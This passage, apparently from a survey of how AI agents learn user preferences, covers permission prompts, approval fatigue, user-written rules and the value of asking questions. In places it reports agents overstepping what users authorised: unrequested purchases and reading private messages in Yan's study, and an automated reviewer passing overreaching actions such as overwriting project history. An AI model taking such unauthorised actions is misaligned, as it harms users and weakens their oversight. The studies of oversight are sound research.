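Users also lose nothing by answering a hypothetical question wrongly, so they may be generous with imaginary money or refuse things they would want in practice. For example, a user who tells the assistant never to book a $30 taxi might want one at midnight in the rain.

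The agent also chooses which cases to raise and how to word them. When Li and colleagues tried the open model Mixtral, one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction. The model's questions stayed on that topic for more than ten turns, until the participant asked to change the subject and said that they loved running. Wording also caused a problem when a participant answered "no" to whether an email address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". Li and colleagues treat the first answer as noise, but the participant may have meant that a full stop was optional, which is consistent with accepting the address. GPT-4o inferred from the "no" that the participant would reject the address.

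The GATE experiments can't show how well hypothetical answers predict live ones, because the test cases were also hypothetical. Participants didn't have to read the articles they chose. Li and colleagues checked whether talking to the model had shifted people's views. Those who had answered its questions judged the test cases much like those who had written descriptions, but this comparison used the share of each group that said "yes", so individual shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

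*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a live test. The system helps someone organise a series of talks by email. The organiser first rehearses with simulated speakers, who may fail to reply or ask to appear by video, and the system turns the organiser's decisions into written rules. In a study with ten people, ratings of how useful these rehearsals were for exposing potential problems rose from 5.8 to 6.5 out of 7 between the first and second sessions.

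Two organisers then used the system for three real events, after each had rehearsed for more than two hours with characters based on the actual speakers. Their rules carried over to predictable situations, but unforeseen ones still came up, and the organisers had to adjust the rules and the tone of the emails. One went back to the simulation for more practice. The rehearsals had missed some situations, but Long and colleagues didn't compare answers to the same case in rehearsal and in a real event, so we can't tell whether the organisers would reverse a decision they had made in rehearsal.

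A proper comparison would have to allow for ordinary inconsistency. Suppose 100 people answer a hypothetical question about a purchase, and 20 decide differently when the purchase is real. If 15 of another 100 people change their answer when asked the same hypothetical question again after the same interval, then only about five of the 20 reversals come from the difference between imagining the purchase and facing it.

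Until someone measures this, an agent can treat hypothetical answers as weak evidence. In *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the preferences people state when setting up an agent as a starting estimate, which later feedback can overturn. The shopping assistant could, for example, count a hypothetical "yes" as two live approvals, so three live refusals would outweigh it. Jin and colleagues keep permissions and mandatory confirmations outside this process, so a stated preference can't remove a required check.

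On a benchmark, an agent using the system matched a synthetic preference about reply length better than the same agent without it, but did not clearly complete more tasks.

An agent also has to notice when a live case falls outside the cases it asked about. Long and colleagues tested this on 100 messages from speakers. A language model correctly judged whether a message needed the organiser's attention 93 per cent of the time when it saw some examples and the organiser's current rules, and 88 per cent of the time when it saw only the examples.

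### When to ask for the reason

Suppose the assistant asks about a $15 phone charger from the usual shop, and the user says no. The household has never bought one, so the user may have refused because they want to approve all new items. Or they may think cheap chargers are a fire risk, already own five, or prefer to choose electronics themselves.

If eight explanations are equally likely, the assistant needs at least three more yes/no answers to be sure of finding the right one. Asking "Why not?" could identify it in one reply, and could also produce an explanation the assistant had not considered, like the nut allergy. But if only two explanations remain and an easy case separates them, asking about that case is better, because the user can answer with one tap.

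Asking for the reason also helps when the user hesitates, because in a case like the $30 jacket, a reply such as "It depends who it's for" would show which fact is missing.

In GATE, participants could say more than "yes" or "no" even when judging an edge case. GPT-4 asked one participant about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant said this would probably be fine, but stealing to get back at the corporation would not. The reply labelled the case and also introduced motive, which could help predict many other answers. Some of the open questions asked for reasons too, but Li and colleagues didn't test those separately, so their results don't show how much reasons add.

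When a user gives a reason, they are proposing a rule, and the participant who insisted on ".com" or "co.uk" shows how incomplete such a rule can be. The assistant can test the rule with another near miss. If the user says that cheap chargers are a fire risk, the assistant could ask whether a $15 charger with a recognised safety certificate would be acceptable. A "yes" would support the explanation, while a "no" would mean that something else matters as well or that the user doesn't trust the certificate.

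## When an agent asks permission for a live action

A permission prompt is about an action the agent is ready to take and will take only if the user agrees, whereas a question asked in advance can be about any case. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. The log of their answers looks like a large supply of ready-made training examples, since each entry is a real case with a yes or a no.

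### Is a permission prompt a membership query?

A permission prompt such as "May I order this $4 dish soap?" has the form of a membership query, because it names one case and gets a yes or a no. But Angluin's learner picks cases whose answers will be informative, whereas the assistant asks about soap because the soap has run out. All 36 of its original rules allow the soap, so the answer eliminates none of them. A prompt about the $45 refurbished phone would eliminate at least six, but the assistant would ask only if somebody needed a phone. Its prompts are closer to the stream of orders that a passive learner watches, except that they contain only actions the assistant already thought worth taking.

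Most of the answers are also predictable. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. A learner that knew only this rate would gain at most 0.19 bits per answer on average, compared with one bit from a question whose two answers were equally likely.

The meaning of an approval is often unclear. Suppose the user approves a $30 water filter. They may have looked at the filter and wanted it, in which case the answer is a proper label. They may have been on the phone and tapped the button to clear the screen. Or they may have assumed that the assistant had already compared the filters, in which case the approval reflects their trust in the assistant and gives the learner very little information about filters. Refusals can be unclear too. A user who refuses the filter may object to that model, to the shop, or to filtering water at all. *Let the Agent Do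 It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

Finally, the user's answer affects what happens next. If the user approves the $5 tea, tea becomes a repeat item, so the next order for it is a different case. A user who approves coffee on Monday may refuse it on Tuesday because the cupboard is full. Refusing can also hold up a task, which gives the user a reason to approve something they don't much like. But real money is at stake, so users answer somewhat more carefully than they would a hypothetical question.

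### How closely people read the prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. These are self-reports, so respondents were probably less careful than they said.

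But 76.6 per cent of respondents said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. An approved deletion is therefore probably better evidence of consent than an approved file read. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

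Reading a prompt carefully doesn't help if it leaves out the deciding fact. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains. The question about the $30 jacket also left out the deciding fact, but there the user could have asked who the jacket was for.

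To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

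Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode, in which a model reviews each action instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, some of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent could be because people who click quickly get through more prompts. The commands were also clearly dangerous, not borderline, so the study measures whether people notice an obvious problem. It can't show how they would answer if they noticed the action and had to think about it.

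Even so, the result suggests how little a learner should read into a hasty approval. Suppose a user refuses 1 per cent of the actions they want and, like the testers, 13.6 per cent of those they don't want. An approval then multiplies the odds that they wanted the action by

0.99 / 0.864 ≈ 1.15,

which is hardly any evidence. A refusal multiplies the odds that they didn't want it by 13.6. For a careful user who stops 95 per cent of unwanted actions, one approval would multiply the odds by about 20. It would take 22 hasty approvals to match that, and only if each were a fresh decision. Someone who approves from habit is likely to make the same mistake every time, so the repetitions may add almost nothing.

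Anthropic contrasts the prompts with plans, in which Claude Code sets out what it intends to do before starting. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. That may be right, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a user had a 3 per cent chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would reject 39 per cent of sixteen-step plans without paying more attention to each step. A rejected plan is also hard to learn from, because the rejection alone doesn't show which step the user objected to.

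In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The log contains no answers about actions that ran without a prompt, so a learner that used only the prompts would miss much of what the agent did.

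### Rules that users write in advance

A user can settle many prompts at once with an allow-rule. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes some systems that offer a fixed menu such as "always", "once" and "never", others that let users fill in a structured rule, and some that let them write code. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), the agent's permission system answers each request with "allow", "deny" or "ask". It must never silently allow an action outside the current policy, and it should learn from the user's answers to ask less often.

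*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people without a software background could use such rules. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and travelling to the airport. The day's tasks required eleven of the actions. The other seven were *overreach*, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

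One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had already reviewed the actions. It allowed eight and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

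| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Required actions nearly always went through in all three groups.

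The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They may have seen "ask" as the cautious choice, but when the prompt came, they usually said yes. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133.

The 67 per cent approval rate covers only actions for which people in this group had chosen "ask", because they saw no prompt otherwise. The figures for reading messages therefore exclude anyone who had chosen "never" for private information. Even when all seven actions are counted for everyone, 60 per cent of overreach still went ahead, against 40 per cent in the group without rules. Selection alone can't explain that gap, and Yan's design can't identify the cause. The study also took place online, with no real money or messages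 at stake. Yan recruited some of the third group later without random assignment, although the result was similar without them.

Yan separates what the task authorises from what the user prefers. Booking a $35 ride to the airport was part of the task, but a participant might still want the assistant to ask first. Phoning the airport to confirm the flight was not part of the task, yet 30 of the 34 people who approved every action allowed it. Approving that call is good evidence that the user doesn't mind such calls, but no evidence that the original request covered them. If the assistant records both kinds of answer as "allowed", it mixes two concepts with different boundaries.

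Participants' preferences weren't settled either. Before the simulated day, they had judged two examples in each category. Of the cases of overreach that "ask" rules later referred to them, 56 matched an example that the same participant had answered with "never". Participants approved 24 of those 56. The examples were more general than the actions, so some of these approvals may be consistent with the earlier answers. Someone might reject optional extras in general and still be happy with $12 travel insurance.

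### Predicting the user's answer

If people approve too readily and avoid writing firm rules, a program could try to predict their answers instead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) contrasts an "always allow" button, which permanently allows one action, with a learned preference, which can extend to similar actions and fade with time. *Hedwig* (2026) uses a developer's past interactions with a coding agent to decide when the agent should check in, but stores hard constraints separately.

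In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data a task might use, such as a passport number for a flight booking, participants could choose to share it always, share it but ask next time, withhold it but ask next time, or never share it. The researchers then combined a language model that saw the person's earlier decisions with a method that looked for people who had made similar choices.

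The combined system predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly. On the 25.9 per cent of cases where it was most confident, it was right 94.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on the person's own history. With no earlier decisions from that person, it was 66.9 per cent, slightly worse than always predicting "share", which would have been right for 69 per cent of the decisions in the data. With decisions from one to four earlier requests, it rose to 77.7 per cent.

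However, Wu and colleagues tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers. When the requested data was necessary, these made up less than half of all answers, and in the rest people wanted the assistant to ask again. The 85.1 per cent accuracy therefore applies only to cases on which people were willing to commit themselves, and the test left out many that they may have found borderline. Accuracy also varied by type of data. It was 100 per cent for hobbies and interests but 59.1 per cent for payment details, on which participants disagreed much more.

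The study found that people often made the same decision about different pieces of data within an area such as entertainment or finance. Nobody answered the same question again weeks later, so the result doesn't show whether a person's answers stay the same over time.

Participants also tended to grant too much. When they wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary for the task, they shared it 78 per cent of the time. Even when they correctly saw it was unnecessary, they shared it 38 per cent of the time. A system that predicted their answers perfectly would overshare as often as they did.

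*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency with phone apps. In the study, 307 people each wrote a short statement about their attitude to privacy. They then made a total of 14,682 decisions about whether apps should have access to things such as their location or contacts. They granted 45 per cent of requests in the six scenarios where the request had no apparent benefit or was unrelated to what the app was doing.

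Giving GPT-4o the person's statement raised its agreement with their individual decisions only slightly, from 66.5 to 70.4 per cent. Agreement rose by up to 55 percentage points for some people and fell by up to 33 for others. Some of those for whom it fell had written strong statements that their own decisions contradicted. Adding eight of a person's decisions left overall agreement about the same. For 71 people who had made specific comments on the model's choices, adding those comments raised agreement by only about one percentage point. Both additions made the model more cautious. So the gain that Wu and colleagues got from a short history may not carry over to other settings.

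When the model and the participant had disagreed about whether to allow a request, the researchers showed the participant the model's choice and its reasons. Participants then sided with the model 49 per cent of the time. They were more likely to do so if they had originally allowed the request (60 per cent) than if they had denied it (27 per cent). It seems that participants had given many of the original approvals without careful thought. But Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's reasons were correct or merely persuasive. A learner that treats the revised answers as the user's true boundary may therefore be learning its own opinion instead of the user's.

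The study also partly compares imagined decisions with live ones. Some participants reported which permissions they had granted on their own Android phones, and in the study they had allowed 77 per cent of those permissions. The comparison covers only granted permissions, because Android doesn't distinguish between a permission the user refused and one that no app ever requested.

Both studies define "too much" by what the task or app needs. Someone who knows that a fitness app doesn't need their contacts, but doesn't mind sharing them, isn't mistaken about their own preferences when they approve the request. As with the call to the airport, the approval may correctly label what the person is willing to allow but incorrectly label what the app needs.

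### What an approval log can teach

Suppose the shopping assistant has a log of 200 prompts, with 194 approvals and six refusals. The log shows which purchases are routine for the household. The assistant can learn more from each refusal than from each approval, especially if the user gave reasons. A refusal helps most when the refused purchase closely resembles an approved one. If the user allowed one brand of battery and refused another at the same price from the same shop, the assistant learns that something other than price and seller matters.

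The log is much less useful for locating a price limit. Suppose the most expensive approved purchase cost $48 and the cheapest refused one cost $90. If price is the only consideration, limits of $50, $60, $70 and $80 all fit. Another hundred approvals of cheap items like soap and coffee would not narrow the range. The $48 approval could also have been hasty, in which case the true limit might be lower. To narrow the range, the assistant needs a decision on a purchase between $48 and $90. If no such purchase comes up, it may have to ask about one in advance.

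The assistant also cannot infer from the log that the user would allow an action because they have allowed a related one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of the company's automated reviewer let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. The assistant would make the same mistake if it treated approval of a $12 gift for a colleague as permission to buy gifts for the whole office.

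A developer can make later entries easier to interpret by storing more than the answer and the wording of the prompt. The number of prompts just before an answer gives some indication of fatigue. If the user cancels or returns a purchase they had approved, the assistant should record that with the approval. It should also record which purchases went through under a standing rule, so that it doesn't count them as decisions the user made.

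## What a question costs and when it is worth asking

The assistant asked ten questions to find a spending limit, and on another day it might ask ten about soap and coffee. The user can approve soap at a glance but may have to think hard about a purchase near the limit. The *burden* of a question is what it takes from the person who answers: time to read and consider it, the interruption, and some of the attention they would have given to later questions. A learner that picks harder questions may need fewer of them, but the total burden can still rise.

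### Whether uncertain cases take longer

Hachey, Alex and Becker (2005), in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, worked with two doctoral students who marked the names of telescopes, quasars and spectral features in astronomy abstracts. A learner that chose sentences on which two models disagreed reached a given score after about 24,000 words, compared with about 39,000 when sentences were chosen at random.

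Both students had also labelled the same 1,000 random sentences. They took longer per word and agreed with each other less on the sentences that most divided the models than on the random ones. The selected words would have to take about 63 per cent longer than random ones to cancel the saving, and Hachey and colleagues conclude that selection was still useful. Difficulty for the models was also only weakly linked to difficulty for the students. Among words that at least one student had marked as part of a name, the correlation between the models' disagreement and the students' agreement was −0.12, so many of the words that divided the models were probably easy for the students.

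Later studies had similar results. In *dopanim* (2024), which uses photographs of animals that look alike, people took almost a second longer on average to label images picked by uncertainty sampling than images picked at random. *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024) reports that labellers became less confident over successive rounds, possibly because the system gave increasing weight to the model's uncertainty. In an earlier study of redacted emails, *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), analysts estimated that a batch of 20 cases took them 10.6 minutes, or about 32 seconds per case.

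The time a question takes also depends on who answers it. Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, timed two linguists, an expert and a non-expert, as they labelled the parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. The expert took 4.1 seconds per part and the non-expert 8.0. When the system chose uncertain clauses instead of random ones, the share of labels that matched an existing annotation fell from 70 to 61 per cent for the expert and from 74 to 60 per cent for the non-expert. Some of the expert's mismatches weren't mistakes, because her analysis of the language had changed since the original annotation.

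### Savings in labels and savings in time

Baldridge and Palmer trained a model on each linguist's labels and compared its accuracy over the first three and a half hours of work. When the expert labelled clauses the model was unsure about, the model's average error was about 6 per cent lower than when he labelled random ones. The non-expert's labels showed about the same improvement when he worked without seeing the model's suggested labels. When he could see them, choosing uncertain clauses raised the average error by 9 per cent. Baldridge and Palmer point out that he may have trusted the suggestions on the clauses where the model was unsure.

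*Active Learning with a Human In The Loop* (Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok, 2012), a paper from the research organisation MITRE, found that active learning saved nothing once the true cost of human annotation was counted. In the simulations, active learning had a large advantage when annotation was measured in sentences but a much smaller one when it was measured in words, because most of the selection methods favoured long sentences. Annotation times varied widely and were hard to predict, and in simple implementations people had to wait while the system retrained. MITRE left active learning out of its annotation tools.

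*Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* (Haertel, Ringger and colleagues, 2008) reported a much more favourable result for grammatical tagging of English. It estimated that selection could reach 96.5 per cent accuracy in 77 per cent fewer hours than random sampling. However, those hours were calculated from a model of annotation cost, and the task was different from MITRE's. Baldridge and Palmer report that Settles, Craven and Friedland, also in 2008, found that the cost of a label varies by example and by annotator, and that accounting for cost can improve active learning but predicting it is difficult.

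### Cheaper ways to put the same question

Changing how a question is asked can save as much work as choosing a different question. In Baldridge and Osborne's *Active Learning and the Total Cost of Annotation* (2004), annotators picked the correct grammatical analysis of a sentence by answering a series of small questions about it. Each sentence took between 1 and 14 of these decisions, with an average of 3.34. Baldridge and Osborne then calculated the effect of showing annotators only the analyses that the model rated as more likely than chance. The table gives the number of decisions needed to reach three levels of accuracy.

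| Sentences | 65% accuracy | 70% accuracy | 73% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 820 | 1,950 | 3,680 |
| Uncertain | 690 | 1,200 | 2,050 |
| Random, with shortlist | 670 | 1,350 | 2,430 |
| Uncertain, with shortlist | 680 | 1,120 | 1,760 |

The shortlist alone provided most of the saving that selection did. These figures count one extra decision when the shortlist lacked the right answer, but they assume that annotators would always notice. A hurried person might pick the best of the wrong options. Corrections also take time, and *Beyond Active Learning* (2023) describes an experiment to estimate how much by timing people as they checked suggested image labels, half of which were wrong.

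*Anytime Active Learning* (Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic, 2014) investigates asking for a label before the person has finished looking, for example after 25 words of a document. This saves reading time but may hide the deciding fact, as in the question about the $30 jacket.

### The price of an interruption

Unlike the linguists and astronomers, who had set aside time for labelling, an assistant's user may be driving or in a meeting. A prompt takes up the seconds spent on it plus the time the user needs to get back to what they were doing. Cutting the number of prompts may not save much time. In Yan's simulated day of errands, automated review removed almost half of the prompts but saved only about 15 per cent of the time, perhaps because it removed mostly the easy ones.

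Sun and colleagues simulated their users, so they had to set the penalty for each question themselves. The largest penalty, for a question that would require the user to read code, was half the reward for complete success at the task. They also class a session as high-effort if the agent gets a vague task wrong without asking anything, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake. An agent judged only by how rarely it interrupts would get credit for such a session.

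### The value of a question

To decide whether to ask, an agent can compare the price of a question with the harm the answer is likely to prevent. The *value of a question* is

V = min(L_act, L_refrain) − L_answer − c,

where L_act and L_refrain are the expected losses from acting and from refraining without asking, L_answer is the expected loss from the best decision after hearing the answer, and c is the price. The agent should ask when V is above zero.

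In an illustrative example, an action has a 0.1 probability of being unwanted. Carrying out an unwanted action costs the user $50, omitting a wanted one costs $5, and asking a question costs $2.

- Acting costs 0.1 × 50 = $5.00 on average.
- Refraining costs 0.9 × 5 = $4.50.
- Asking a user who always answers correctly costs only the $2.00 price of the question.

The value of the question is therefore 4.50 − 0 − 2 = $2.50. But if the user approves all wanted actions and stops only 13.6 per cent of unwanted ones, the rate in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the remaining mistakes cost 0.1 × 0.864 × 50 = $4.32. Adding the $2 price of the question brings the total to $6.32, which is worse than acting without asking, and refraining is now the best option. Even a free question would save only $0.18 compared with refraining, and the user would have to stop more than half of unwanted actions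 for a $2 question to be worth asking.

With the same costs, the best choice depends on how likely the action is to be unwanted.

| User | Act without asking | Ask | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers correctly | Below 4% | 4% to 60% | Above 60% |
| Stops 95% of unwanted actions | Below 4.2% | 4.2% to 40% | Above 40% |
| Stops 13.6% of unwanted actions | Below 9.1% | Never | Above 9.1% |

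A perfect answer is worth most when the chance of harm is about 9 per cent, because acting and refraining then look equally bad. Uncertainty sampling would instead select a case with a 50 per cent chance, where the answer carries more than twice as much information. But refraining in that case costs only $2.50 on average, so the answer is worth $0.50 after subtracting the price of the question.

A question can also reduce the attention given to later ones, which adds to its cost. In Anthropic's test, the refusal rate fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 prompts. If fatigue caused the whole fall, each prompt lowered the rate by roughly 0.24 points. If twenty more prompts followed, each for an action with the same 10 per cent chance of a $50 loss, one extra question would add 20 × 0.1 × 50 × 0.0024 = $0.24 to the expected loss from missed mistakes.

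Subtracting a question's price from its benefit works when the agent can ask every question that is worth its price. If attention is limited, the agent should compare questions by benefit per unit of price. Suppose one kind of question prevents $6 of loss for $1 of attention and another prevents $10 for $4. The second kind has the higher net value ($6 against $5), but a user with $4 of attention to spare would do better to answer four of the first kind, which together prevent $24 of loss. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues later tested a selection method of this kind, called return on investment, on English part-of-speech tagging and found that it could reduce total annotation costs.

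### Answers that settle later cases

The calculation so far assumes that each answer is used only once. If one correct answer settles ten similar purchases, a $2 question prevents ten losses of $4.50, so its net value rises from $2.50 to $43. Reuse can also justify asking about an action the agent would otherwise take without asking. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a purchase is unwanted, and buying it unasked loses $1 on average, a $2 question isn't worth asking. But if the answer covers ten such purchases, buying them all unasked loses $10 on average, so the question is worth asking. The question about the $5 tea was worth asking for the same reason, since its answer applied to every new item.

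Reusing an answer also repeats any mistake in it. The hasty user's answer saves $0.18 per case, so in theory it would cover its cost after twelve cases. But a wrong approval could lead the assistant to make up to twelve unwanted purchases in that time, unless the user complained sooner. The saving would also disappear if the user wrongly refused just 4 per cent of wanted purchases, because that would cost another $0.18 per case.

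Concept evolution makes old answers less reliable, and approvals need rechecking sooner than refusals. Suppose a user always answers correctly, but the chance that they have changed their mind about a kind of purchase rises by one percentage point each week. By the table above, an approval is worth checking after four weeks, when the chance that the purchase is unwanted reaches 4 per cent. A refusal is worth checking only after forty weeks, when that chance has fallen from 100 to 60 per cent. An assistant that rechecked every answer after the same interval would either trust old approvals for too long or ask again about refusals too soon.

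Answers collected for one model can be less useful to its replacement, even if they are still true. When Baldridge and Osborne trained one model on sentences chosen by another, it needed 12 to 128 per cent more decisions than with sentences it had chosen itself to reach the same accuracy. In the worst case it needed 2,650 decisions, compared with 1,160 for random sentences. The loss was generally smaller when the two models ranked possible analyses similarly. A developer who expects to change models should count fewer future uses for each answer. If the new model could use the answer for only the first five of those ten purchases, for example because the assistant had not stored the full listing, the question's value would fall from $43 to $20.50.

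### Four policies for asking

An assistant could ask whenever its confidence is below a threshold, ask its questions in batches, ask for a rule, or refuse all doubtful cases. For a rough comparison, suppose ten purchases each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being unwanted, with the same losses as before. A question costs $2, of which $1.50 is for the interruption and $0.50 is for reading and answering. Writing a rule costs $6. The hasty user stops 13.6 per cent of unwanted purchases, whether by answering questions or by writing a rule.

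| Policy | Total cost, perfect user | Total cost, hasty user | What it assumes about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask below a confidence threshold | $20.00 | $63.20 | They consider each question whenever it arrives |
| Ask in one batch | $6.50 | $49.70 | They can wait, and read the tenth question as carefully as the first |
| Ask for a rule | $6.00 | $49.20 | They know their rule, can state it and will keep to it |
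| Refuse throughout the band | $45.00 | $45.00 | They lose little when the assistant leaves something out |

A *confidence threshold* should depend on what is at stake. An assistant that asks whenever it is less than 95 per cent sure will interrupt the user about a $4 bar of soap, even though a mistake could hardly cost more than the question. For a non-refundable flight that could waste $500, a $2 question is worth asking even at 99 per cent confidence. A threshold also fails when the assistant is confident but wrong, so it would never lead to a question about the cigarettes.

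Users differ in how much they mind being asked. The system by Jin and colleagues starts with a fixed penalty for each way of gathering information and learns from feedback how much to adjust it for each user. If it learns that a user dislikes needless clarifying questions, it can apply this in other situations. But it receives only one score for the whole interaction, so a poor score could mean that the user disliked the question, the answer, or both.

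Asking questions in a *batch* interrupts the person only once, but later questions in the batch can't depend on earlier answers. Finding a spending limit between $1 and $1,024 takes ten separate questions, which cost $20. If the assistant sends three prices at a time, each set of answers cuts the range to a quarter, so it needs fifteen questions in five messages, which cost $15. Sending all 1,023 questions at once would cost $513. For ordinary labelling, small batches seem to lose little. Clancy and colleagues saw no difference in their simulated learning curves when they increased the batch from five sentences to twenty. Hachey and colleagues chose batches of 50 as a compromise, because smaller ones required more retraining and larger ones could strain the annotators.

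Asking the user for a *rule* could reveal the spending limit in one exchange. If the rule catches four in five unwanted purchases, the ten purchases cost $16 in total, which is still less than asking about each one. Over a long period, the cost of stating the rule hardly matters, and the comparison depends on how often the rule is wrong. A rule that lets through unwanted purchases in more than 4 per cent of cases then costs more than asking a user who never makes mistakes every time. The user may also put the decision off by writing only "ask" as the rule, as most of Yan's participants did.

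*Refusing throughout a band* is the best policy for the hasty user in this example, and it suits someone who is torn and would rather not be asked. It works badly when a missed purchase matters, as with medicine. The user may not notice what the assistant has left out, and since the assistant neither asks nor buys, it gets no new evidence that could narrow the band. A weekly list of refused purchases would give the user a chance to object, with only one interruption a week.
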